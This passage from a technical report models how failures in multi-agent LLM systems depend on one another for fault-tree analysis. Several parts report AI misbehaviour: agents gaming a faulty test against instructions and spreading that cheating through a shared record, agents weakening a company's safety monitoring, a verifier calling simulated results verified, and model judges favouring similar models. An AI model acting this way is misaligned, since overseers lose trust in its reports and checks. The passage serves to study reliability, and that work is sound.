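The effect is small largely because of how the model defines the shared cause. Tunctürk and colleagues take the shared fraction from the failure probability of the most reliable model, since a cause that defeats all three can't occur more often than the best one fails. GPT-5-mini hardly ever fails, so the shared cause is always rare. The model cannot represent a weakness that only the other two share. On the seven harder substances, those two would fail together in about 4% of runs if their failures were independent, but their individual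 failure rates are compatible with joint failure in anywhere from 0% to 10% of runs.

The observed failures don't establish which of these is right. If the two weaker models failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, but there were no such runs. However, Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in all ten runs on each of three substances and never on the other four, while all seven failures of Gemini-2.5-Flash were on a single substance. If that substance had been one of the three, there would have been seven joint failures. With failures grouped this way, the only possible counts were seven and zero, and the predicted three is their probability-weighted average. If chance determined which substances each model failed on, the probability of no overlap would be 4/7, or 57%.

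In this experiment, the substance acts as the common cause, and knowing it lets us predict almost perfectly which models will fail. A fault tree conditioned on the substance would need only nine trivial solutions, but its failure probabilities couldn't be used to predict failures on a tenth substance. For that, an engineer would need a broader common cause, such as page layout or the number of hazard statements, and enough test cases to measure its effect.

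## Do agent failures stay within separable parts?

A solver can split an agent's fault tree into modules only if a failure in one part of the agent leaves the other parts unaffected. This would be plausible if most faults began and ended in one component, separate branches shared few components, and the interfaces between components stopped errors from passing. Researchers have studied bug reports, recordings of failed runs, and runs with deliberately injected faults. None of these studies was designed to supply fault tree inputs, so their results need some adapting.

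### Faults in agent software

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. They chose Python projects on GitHub with more than 1,000 stars and at least 30 reported issues, and collected closed issues and merged code changes. They used GPT-4.1 to remove items that were not about bugs, then drew a random sample from the remaining 13,602 in proportion to project type. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and 37 from finished applications.

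They assigned 155 faults to infrastructure, 86 to reasoning and control, 67 to context and memory, and 62 to tools and integration. These counts add up to 370, not 385. The most common root cause, with 101 faults, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the data another expected. Dependency drift, in which an outside library changes and breaks the agent's code, was second with 79.

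A data mismatch involves two components by definition, but it doesn't have to spread. If the receiving component rejects the data with an error message, the wrong value goes no further, although the run may stop. Dependency drift is a clearer problem for modules, because one library can serve every agent on a machine. However, 60 of the faults appeared while developers were building or installing the software, so they would not belong in a fault tree of a run.

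Shah and colleagues write that failures "rarely remain localized", but they don't count how many faults crossed from one component to another. Their evidence is association rules, which record how often two labels occur on the same fault. For example, of the 28 faults whose symptom was installation errors, 26 had dependency drift as their cause. A cause and its symptom can both lie in one component, so a rule like this doesn't show that the fault spread.

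The kinds of failure found also depend on where researchers look. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) classified 1,196 failures from GitHub and 397 from research papers. Most of the GitHub failures concerned tools, interfaces and infrastructure, while the papers emphasised planning and reasoning. Part of the difference may come from what GitHub users and researchers can see and choose to report. The classification also has a "mixed" class for failures caused by interaction between the agent and the system around it, which would be hard to place in a single module.

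### Where errors enter in failed runs

Recordings of runs can show an error's path, which bug reports usually can't. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In each run, they looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, and recorded the kind of state in which it began:

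| Where the error began | Runs |
|---|---|
| Task and knowledge state, such as plans, beliefs and context | 71 |
| Coordination state, such as messages and shared memory | 11 |
| The interface to tools | 10 |
| Files, databases and outside services | 2 |
| The model or the computer it runs on | 1 |

Errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the 88 runs from Who&When, a public dataset of failed runs. Of the 95 runs, the error stayed within one kind of state in 10, reached two kinds in 42, and reached three or more in 43. Typically, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, and the belief then led to a wrong action.

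An error can reach more than one kind of state within a single component. If a worker misreads a web page and then makes a wrong tool call, the error has moved from the worker's beliefs to the tool interface without leaving the worker. So in some of the 85 runs where an error reached more than one kind of state, it may have stayed within one module, and those runs would not be evidence against modules.

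In 68 runs (72%), something in the recording contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in seven. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified. The agents or their harness responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the corrupted state, and none removed all of it.

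The finding that no response worked follows largely from the choice of runs. All 95 runs had failed, and the researchers traced only errors that reached the failure. If a response had removed an error completely, the run might have succeeded and stayed out of the sample. The same selection affects the figures on spread. Suppose agents make 1,000 errors and correct 900 of them on the spot, while the other 100 spread and cause their runs to fail. A study of the failed runs would find that every error spread, although 90% of the 1,000 did not.

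The labels are also uncertain. The language model Claude annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of agreement with human annotators on the new labels. They compared Claude's starting points with existing human labels for the decisive mistake. The starting point was within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs and earlier than it in 37, which could happen if the decisive mistake followed from an earlier one. Finding the right step is difficult for language models. The method in *Diagnosing with Insights* located the labelled step in only 22% to 34% of the Who&When runs that came from a hand-built system. The same paper points out that stronger agents may correct their early mistakes, so early errors may matter less in newer systems.

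Errors can also arise from the interaction between agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents worked over several rounds. Problems with correcting errors and reaching agreement were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many failures emerged only after the agents had seen one another's answers. If every agent reads every other agent's answer, the dependency graph is dense and the agents cannot be separate modules.

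### Shared parts that a diagram of agents omits

Wang and colleagues also found that the agents shared a dependency on the model provider's content filter, which a diagram of the agents would leave out. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from the hand-built system, the filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and this ended the loop. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these 25 failures. The researchers confirmed the finding by searching the text of all 184 runs in the dataset, so it doesn't depend on Claude's annotations.

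A fault tree could represent the filter as the trigger of a functional dependency, just as it could represent an outage at the provider. But a filter reacts to the text it receives. If a browsing agent copies a passage from a web page into the shared conversation, the orchestrator's next request may send that passage to the filter. The filter's failure rate would then depend on what the other agents had read, and the analyst could not treat the filter's failure as an independent basic event.

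A monitor can also depend on the agent it watches. For example, ABC News reported on two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### What happens to an injected fault

Fault injection avoids the selection problem in studies of failed runs because researchers cause a fault and then follow every run, including those in which the error does not spread.

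Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, and compared each run with a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. Over 1,085 pairs, the fault raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 tasks that the agents got right without the fault, they got 286 wrong with it, and in 157 of these cases they never repeated the call with the right argument. The models were older, such as GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. The harness also let them answer before a tool had run, so many runs contained no working tool call to corrupt. In the 376 pairs where the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

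Agents are more likely to notice a fault when the tool reports an error. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it was an explicit error, 58.8% when it was a plausible but wrong value, and 26.8% when nothing was wrong. An instruction to check every result did not help the two models that received it.

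Kraishan also measured recovery by checking whether a run with a fault left files, bookings and other records in the same state as a separate run without one. Two runs without faults matched 63.3% of the time. The match rate fell to 39.9% with a missing tool, but stayed between 59% and 61% with a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value. This is some evidence that agents can contain faults, but each fault occurred only once, and later calls worked normally. The measure also does not detect a wrong value that the agent reports but doesn't write to a record, and in a multi-agent system, another agent may act on that report.

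Newer models still rely on false tool results. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, tested agents on two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and two DeepSeek models, and counted the runs in which an agent treated a false result as fact at least once:

| False tool result | Runs in which the agent relied on it |
|---|---|
| The return date of a trip moved earlier | 149 of 149 |
| The wrong type of payment | 89 of 150 |
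| The wrong option for an ordered product | 47 of 58 |
| A report that a booking had changed when it had not | 101 of 141 |

For the first two faults, the same tool result also contained information that contradicted the false value. For the last fault, a paired test found that removing an interface cue to read the booking back after a change raised reliance on the false report from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. Late checks were still useful. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent relied on the report and only later saw the unchanged booking, it no longer endorsed the report at the end.

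These experiments cover only single agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected 15,882 faults into the messages between agents, and 80.2% of the affected runs failed. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. The share rose to 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message and left the rest readable. For some tasks, the scoring counted a correct answer as a failure if the required evidence had not arrived, so the failure rate overstates how often the answers were wrong.

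The layout of the agents strongly affected how often runs with a fault succeeded. In two layouts, the worker's evidence had only one route to the agent that made the final decision, and about 3% of these runs succeeded. A third layout also sent the evidence directly from the worker to that agent, and 53.0% succeeded. Switching to this layout made between 19% and 27% of failed runs succeed, while switching to another model did so for at most 4.5%. This supports the view that designers can control how far errors spread. But the second route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. If the worker's evidence had already been wrong, both routes would have carried the same mistake.

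One result also suggests that the dependence between steps can be simple. In 110 runs on website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues deleted a tool result before it reached the other agents. A later result of the same kind arrived in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. A small chain could capture most of this dependence by recording whether the information arrived again.

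### The example with a shared search tool and memory file

In the example with six basic events, the agents and the search tools did not affect one another. Suppose now that the workers and the reviewer all read one memory file, which acquires a false note at a rate of 0.05 per run. While the note is there, their failure rates are ten times as high, as they were on misread tasks. These numbers are again invented. Suppose also that when the first search tool fails, it returns an out-of-date page before the harness switches to the second tool, and that an agent saves this page in the memory file. The tree gains one basic event, M, for the false note, and a functional dependency in which T1 triggers M.

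With a shared memory file, the voting gate is no longer a module, because the same note affects the reviewer. The priority-AND gate is still a module, because everything the note affects lies below it. The link from the search tool joins this module to the spare gate's module, as the expired login did, so the solver has to treat the whole tree as a single module.

| Design | Modules below the top event | States, with identical workers merged | Probability of the top event |
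|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Voting, priority-AND and spare gates | 9, in two chains | 0.65% |
| Shared memory file | Priority-AND and spare gates | 13, in two chains | 1.4% |
| Shared memory file and search tool | None | 15, in one chain | 2.1% |
| Separate files and checked search results | Voting, priority-AND and spare gates | 26, in two chains | 0.87% |

In the third design, false notes appear at a combined rate of 0.1, so 9.5% of runs contain at least one. The priority-AND gate fails in about 16% of those runs and in 0.53% of the others, which is 2.0% of all runs. Adding the runs in which only the search tools fail brings the total to 2.1%.

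Losing the modules adds only two states here because both branches are small. Suppose instead that ten teams with different tasks each have a six-state module like the one in the original example. Ten separate chains have 60 states in total. A single chain for all ten, with a shared file that can go bad at any moment, has up to 2 × 6¹⁰ states, about 121 million.

For exact solving, write access to a shared file matters more than read access. If the agents only read the file, the analyst can avoid the large chain by conditioning on when the false note appears. This no longer works if a worker that has gone wrong can write its own false notes, because the teams then influence one another. The path Wang and colleagues describe, from one agent's belief to another agent's action, is an influence of this kind.

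### Restoring the modules

In the last design in the table, each agent has its own context and memory file, so a false note affects only one agent and the voting gate is a module again. The model needs more states than it would with a shared file, because four files can go bad independently, but the system is safer because one note can no longer mislead both the workers and the reviewer.

An out-of-date page from the shared search tool can reach all four agents even if they use separate files, so the harness has to check search results before any agent sees them. If the check stops every such page, the other two modules also become separable again.

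A real check will miss some bad pages. Treating the modules as separate then changes the probability of the top event by at most the probability that a bad page gets through, because every other run has the same outcome in both models. The first search tool fails in 4.9% of runs. If the agents did the checking and missed 41% of bad pages, the same share as the wrong values they missed in Kraishan's trials, a bad page would get through in 2.0% of runs. The error could then be more than twice the calculated probability of 0.87%.

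To keep the possible error below 0.1 percentage points, the check must miss at most about 2% of bad pages. If it stopped all of about 150 injected bad pages, an engineer could show this with 95% confidence. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool for similar experiments. It changes one tool response, holds the others constant, and compares the run with a clean one.

The kind of check matters too. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, messages with missing parts caused 70% of the silent failures, and code that requires certain fields should catch many of these. It would not catch a complete message with a false value. For that, the harness would need to check a second source, for example by reading a booking back after every change. The harness would also have to act on any contradiction itself, since agents often ignored contradictions that were visible to them. Shah and colleagues recommend typed interfaces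 and isolated modules, but their study did not test either.

The engineer would need a separate test of whether separate contexts stop failures from spreading. One way is to make the reviewer fail on purpose and see whether the workers fail more often. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in a worker's failure probability from 18% to 25%, the engineer would need about 550 runs with the fault and 550 without it. Such tests cover only the faults that the engineer thinks to inject, which might not have included a rejection by the provider's content filter.

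## Do copies of one model fail independently?

Agents with separate contexts, files and logins can still fail together if they run on the same base model. This can make exact solving harder, because a solver can split a tree into modules only if the modules are independent. A shared model can also make solving easier, because symmetry reduction requires only that components be exchangeable, and copies of one model with the same prompt and tools are as close to exchangeable as agents get.

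### Counting agents that influence one another

In the example with six basic events, suppose the first wrong version raises each of the other two workers' failure rates from 0.2 to 1, perhaps because they can read it. The workers are no longer independent, but it still doesn't matter which went wrong first. The agents' module therefore keeps its six states, and only the rate at which a second worker goes wrong changes, from 0.4 to 2. Two or more workers now go wrong in 27.4% of runs instead of 8.7%, and the module fails in 1.6% of runs instead of 0.53%.

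With n identical workers, a solver still only has to track how many have failed, which takes n + 1 states, however strongly each failure raises the failure rates of the rest. Niepert and Van den Broeck (2014) prove a more general version of this in *Tractability through Exchangeability*. In one of their examples, each person is more likely to smoke the more other people smoke. No two people are independent, but the probability of any particular group of smokers depends only on its size. Exact inference is therefore fast, even though the treewidth is as high as it can be.

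The solver can merge only agents with the same prompts, tools and failure rates, because a difference in any of these breaks the symmetry. Different roles also break it. The reviewer and the workers are not interchangeable, even if they run on one model and fail at the same rate, because they are under different gates. A worker's position in a network can also break the symmetry if it determines whose output the worker reads.

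### Repeated runs of one model on one task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has published the results of running many models several times on the same software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed these results for 26 models and 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They counted how often a model either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run. If the runs were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, this would happen for about 60% of model-task pairs. It happened for 83%.

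Runs can fail together more often than independence predicts even if they don't influence one another. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) models runs as independent once the task is fixed, with tasks of the same length differing in difficulty. For example, suppose a model fails 5% of the time on half of the tasks and 95% of the time on the other half. It fails in 50% of runs overall, so if the runs were independent overall, two would both fail 25% of the time. But two runs on the same task both fail about 45% of the time.

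Zhao also tested whether runs that started in the same batch agreed more than runs from different batches, as they might if they shared a server fault. The estimated extra correlation was −0.04 in one release of METR's data and 0.01 in the other. This is only weak evidence that sharing a batch had no effect, because the test would have detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

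If Zhao's interpretation is right, the task is a common cause, and an analyst can condition on it. The analyst needs to know how difficulty varies across tasks, but not the difficulty of each one. Nguyen and Fithian's main statistical model draws a success probability for each pair of AI model and task from a beta distribution, then treats the runs as independent. A single parameter sets how correlated the runs remain after accounting for the task's general difficulty.

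The same method works for the three workers. If each fails 18.1% of the time and the correlation between them is 0.5 (an invented value), at least two fail in 16.6% of runs, compared with 8.7% if they failed independently. The solver averages over the possible failure probabilities and needs no extra states.

### One model on different questions

Agents in a team often work on different parts of a job. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied whether a model's successes on different questions are correlated. The model answers the full set of questions in each of 30 to 100 passes. If two questions are linked, the model tends to get both right on the same passes and both wrong on the others.

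Ali calculated the correlation between every pair of questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Some of these correlations will be high by chance, so Ali compared the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures the strongest common pattern, with the range expected from noise. In 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed, no eigenvalue was above this range. In one run where all the questions in a pass shared a seed, and two where they shared a set of worked examples in the prompt, two to four eigenvalues were above it.

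This is compatible with the METR result. Repeated runs of one task agree because the task is equally hard on every attempt. Ali's test measures whether success on one question is correlated with success on another within the same pass, after allowing for how hard each question is. The model's knowledge is the same on every pass, so it can't cause the model to get two questions right on some passes and wrong on others. Only something that changes between passes but is shared by all the questions in a pass, such as the seed or the prompt, can do that.

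For the same reason, the test can't detect a gap in the model's knowledge that affects two questions. The model would fail both on nearly every pass, and Ali leaves out questions whose results hardly vary. In a fault tree that covers many tasks, such a gap would be a common cause, because it would affect some tasks and not others.

The results for shared prompts are more relevant to agents, which often receive the same instructions and specification. Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters from the worked examples. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but its answers to borderline questions still agreed more on passes that shared an example. An engineer could include the prompt as another common cause if it varies between runs. The evidence comes from small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. At least three-quarters of the time, the test would have missed a common factor that affected only nine questions.

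### Different models with the same mistakes

Using a different base model for each agent might make failures more independent, but different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

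In a majority vote, two workers that give the same wrong answer outvote the third. If the three workers fail independently, exactly two are wrong in 8.1% of runs. On questions with four options, a wrong answer would win this way in 2.7% of all runs if the mistakes matched only by chance, and in 4.8% if they matched 60% of the time. The agreement rates don't show how often two models are wrong together, so an analyst would have to measure that separately.

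Choosing models from different companies may make their failures only slightly more independent. On the first leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of their shared errors, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on 74%. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. An engineer who treated that pair as independent components could be counting one component twice.

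Some of this agreement may come from the format of the questions or from wrong answers that every model tends to choose. Ali found that the strongest pattern across 24 models, apart from general skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and one small model caused much of it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured shared failure in 38 models on ten benchmarks, adjusting for each model's error rate and for how much other models tended to choose the same wrong answers. On their scale, 0 means chance and 1 is the maximum. They also used a compression program to estimate how differently the models write. Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different ones, which is still above chance.

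Using different models therefore makes exact solving harder. Twenty workers on twenty different models may fail together less often, but the solver can no longer merge them. Four models with five workers each would be a compromise, with 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations of failure counts.

A reviewer can also share the workers' weaknesses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are after adjusting for accuracy. This adjustment is needed because two models that are each 90% accurate and make mistakes independently will still both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after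 controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. In a fault tree, the chance that a reviewer misses an error may therefore depend on which model made the error.

Forecasting seems to provide the strongest evidence of shared errors, but the numbers are hard to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so all three models' errors on a question include the same outcome.

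Two forecasters who know nothing would also have highly correlated errors by this definition. Suppose half the outcomes are yes and both forecasters choose their probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have variance 0.25 and the forecasts 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. Spiro's correlations therefore don't show that the models share a flaw. With correlations this high, though, averaging the three forecasts would remove little of the error, because a surprising outcome makes all of them wrong at once.

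### Failures that spread through a shared record

Agents that read one another's work can also cause one another's failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test, so any agent that did this to pass the faulty test was cheating.

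A common cause had a large effect before any agent had seen another's work. Thirty of 68 agents cheated when told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this.

Vaid then put other agents' cheats in a record that the agents could read, labelled as accepted:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
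| 0 | 44% cheated | 17% | 9% |
| 1 | 96% | 58% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 68% | 94% |

Vaid planted the cheats, so the record caused the differences within each column. These differences also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

A solver can handle this kind of spread by counting. Suppose that three Terra agents submit one after another, each reads the earlier submissions, and the checker accepts every cheat. At least two of them cheat with probability

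0.17 × 0.58 + 0.17 × 0.42 × 0.58 + 0.83 × 0.17 × 0.58 = 22%.

If each agent cheated 17% of the time regardless of the others, the probability would be 7.7%. The calculation assumes that honest submissions in the record have no effect. It only has to track how many agents have submitted and how many have cheated.

The experiments also contradict the six-event tree's assumption that a working reviewer makes wrong versions harmless. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record with their labels. Of the 172 agents that then read the record, 59 cheated too. A tree for such a system would need to count rejected cheats as well as accepted ones. Removing rejected work from the record might stop the spread, but Vaid did not test this.

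### When the network has to be part of the state

Counting works only if every agent sees the same record. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and those without one cheated 2% of the time.

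The number of cheaters is no longer enough to predict the next round. In half the networks, the agents were on a triangular grid. On this grid, seven cheaters in a tight cluster have 12 neighbours outside the cluster, while seven far apart have 42. At a rate of 44%, that is about 5 new cheaters in the clustered case and 18 in the spread-out case.

An exact solver would therefore have to record which of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted were cheating, which gives about 3 × 10^57 possible states. The grid has at most 3,072 symmetries, from combining 256 shifts with 12 rotations and reflections. Even if the planted agents broke none of these symmetries, merging equivalent states would still leave about 10^54. A simulation needs only 191 random draws per round.

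Models of epidemics have the same problem. According to *Exact epidemic dynamics for generally clustered, complex networks* (2010), counting the people in each state is enough if everyone is in contact with everyone else. On other networks, symmetries can still reduce the number of states, but *Reducing Spreading Processes on Networks to Markov Population Models* (2019) describes these symmetries as infeasible to find in real networks and too weak to make realistic models solvable. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) instead merges states using symmetries in each node's surroundings, which gives only an approximate answer.

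Whether agents cheated depended even more on the problem they were working on than on their neighbours. When Vaid gave the networks a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. An analyst would have to condition on the problem before modelling how cheating spreads.

### Teams that check less

Working in a team can change an agent's behaviour even if no mistake spreads. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, but a cost limit made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between the two.

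With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome.

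Srinivasan and colleagues found that a team of agents tested the program less often than a single agent did. If the agents decided independently whether to test it, a team would test it more often. Nine agents that each test it 30% of the time would leave it untested in only 4% of runs. The researchers attribute the result to diffusion of responsibility, where each agent keeps to its own part of the job. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program closed the gap for three of the five models.

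This effect doesn't require more states, because the organisation of the team stays the same throughout the run. The engineer has to measure failure rates while the agents work as a team, since rates measured on single agents could be far too low.

### Common cause or spread?

The way failures become dependent largely determines how hard the tree is to solve. For 30 identical workers under one voting gate, the solver would need:

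| Source of dependence | What the solver needs |
|---|---|
| A weakness of the base model that affects some tasks | Two solutions of a 31-state chain (up to 2^k for k weaknesses) |
| A shared prompt that varies between runs | One solution of the 31-state chain for each prompt |
| Less checking in teams | One solution, with rates measured in the team |
| Mistakes that spread through a record everyone reads | One 31-state chain, or 496 states if it counts accepted and rejected mistakes separately |
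| Mistakes that spread between neighbours in an irregular network | One chain with up to 2^30 states, about a billion |

Observed failures may not show whether workers failed from a common cause or because failure spread between them. In the earlier calculation with a correlation of 0.5, the three workers shared an unknown failure probability and did not affect one another. Failures that spread from worker to worker can produce the same joint probabilities. This happens if the first worker fails 18.1% of the time, the second fails 59% of the time after the first fails and 9% after it succeeds, and the third's failure probability depends on the first two in a similar way. In both cases, at least two workers fail in 16.6% of runs.

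The voting gate therefore has the same probability either way, but the remedies differ. Separate records would prevent mistakes from spreading but would not fix a weakness in the base model. An engineer can tell the two causes apart by planting a wrong version in the record, as Vaid did, and checking whether the other workers fail more often.

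## How much of a run must the model remember?

An agent carries its context from step to step, so any step can affect any later one. An exact solution becomes impractical only if these effects can't be summarized briefly. The 40-step agent in the pessimistic case had up to 2^39 histories before its last step because each earlier error raised the later risk by its own amount. If every error raised the risk by the same amount, the solver would need only the number of errors so far, which can take 40 values at that point.

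### Counting errors or telling them apart

Suppose errors enter the context at a rate of 0.5 per run, and each error already there adds another 0.5 to the rate (invented numbers). After one run, the context holds exactly k errors with probability e^(−0.5)(1 − e^(−0.5))^k, and at least three with probability (1 − e^(−0.5))³ = 6.1%. If errors had no effect on later ones, the probability of three or more would be 1.4%. If three errors ruin the run, the chain needs only four states, for zero, one, two, and at least three errors. It needs no more if the agent sometimes repairs an error, because a repair just moves the chain back to a state with fewer errors.

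A count of the errors is enough only if they are interchangeable. If the context holds m facts and the next failure depends on which of them are false, the chain may need 2^m states. It needs more if the order in which they became false also matters. A middle option is to count the errors of each kind.

### Models that follow their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's past errors cause new ones. Models were given a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

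Accuracy fell as the runs went on, which could have been due to the length of the context or to the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled what share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Both explanations were partly true. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call the second effect self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

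This is good evidence that earlier errors cause new ones, and it is compatible with a simple counter of past errors. It doesn't show that a counter is enough, because the researchers varied only the share of wrong answers, not which answers were wrong.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Thinking doesn't always help this much. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested six reasoning models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with errors in the context and an external error signal. Accuracy fell in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set. On one set, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 66% to 25%, and Nemotron-32B from 84% to 77%.

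Sinha and colleagues also tried keeping only the most recent turns in the context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. A short window would also help an exact solver. If the context holds only the last five turns, the chain has to record at most which of those five were wrong, which has 32 possible combinations. But the method worked because the task was Markov, since the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. An agent that fixes software could lose the specification when earlier turns are dropped.

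Errors also cluster in the runs of working agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) is based on 2,620 runs in which human annotators labelled every step as correct or incorrect. Steps were about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step. Wang and colleagues, who traced errors through failed multi-agent runs, point out that task difficulty may explain part of such patterns. If steps never influenced one another, but 5% of tasks had an error rate of 50% per step and the rest had 1%, an error would still be 16 times as likely after a wrong step as after a right one. An analyst could represent this case by conditioning on difficulty, with no memory of past errors.

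### A counter that extra text can break

Errors are not the only thing in the context that can cause failures. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, without thinking, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model wrote how many it had processed so far, along with a few other fields. Left alone, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then inserted extra text before each record:

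| Text before each record | Runs with a counting error |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| The rules of the task | 6 of 8 |
| A list of the codes seen so far | 20 of 20 |
| Irrelevant prose and made-up codes | 20 of 20 |
| Made-up codes, laid out like the list of seen codes | 19 of 20 |

The last row covers only 200 steps per run. The extra text had a much smaller effect, if any, on how the model handled the current record.

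Serval first suspected that relevant text harmed counting more than irrelevant text. The first counting error came at a median of step 18 with the list of seen codes and step 114 with irrelevant prose and codes, even though the list was shorter. But made-up codes in the same layout caused errors about as early as real ones, so Serval withdrew the explanation. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out an effect of relevance.

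The number of past counting errors can't be used to predict the first one in each run, because the count is zero until then. If the harness inserts the same text at every step, the analyst can account for it with a higher failure rate and no extra state.

The model's behavior after a counting error was also simple. Serval added 10 to one count in the model's history, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When the harness put the correct count before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. A chain could represent most of this behavior with two states, one for a correct count and one for a wrong count.

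Repeated reminders also worked while irrelevant text kept arriving. The counter failed in none of 20 runs when the correct count came before each message, compared with 15 without it and 19 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after an error was less reliable. Eight of 15 runs recovered for at least five steps, and four of those eight later went wrong again.

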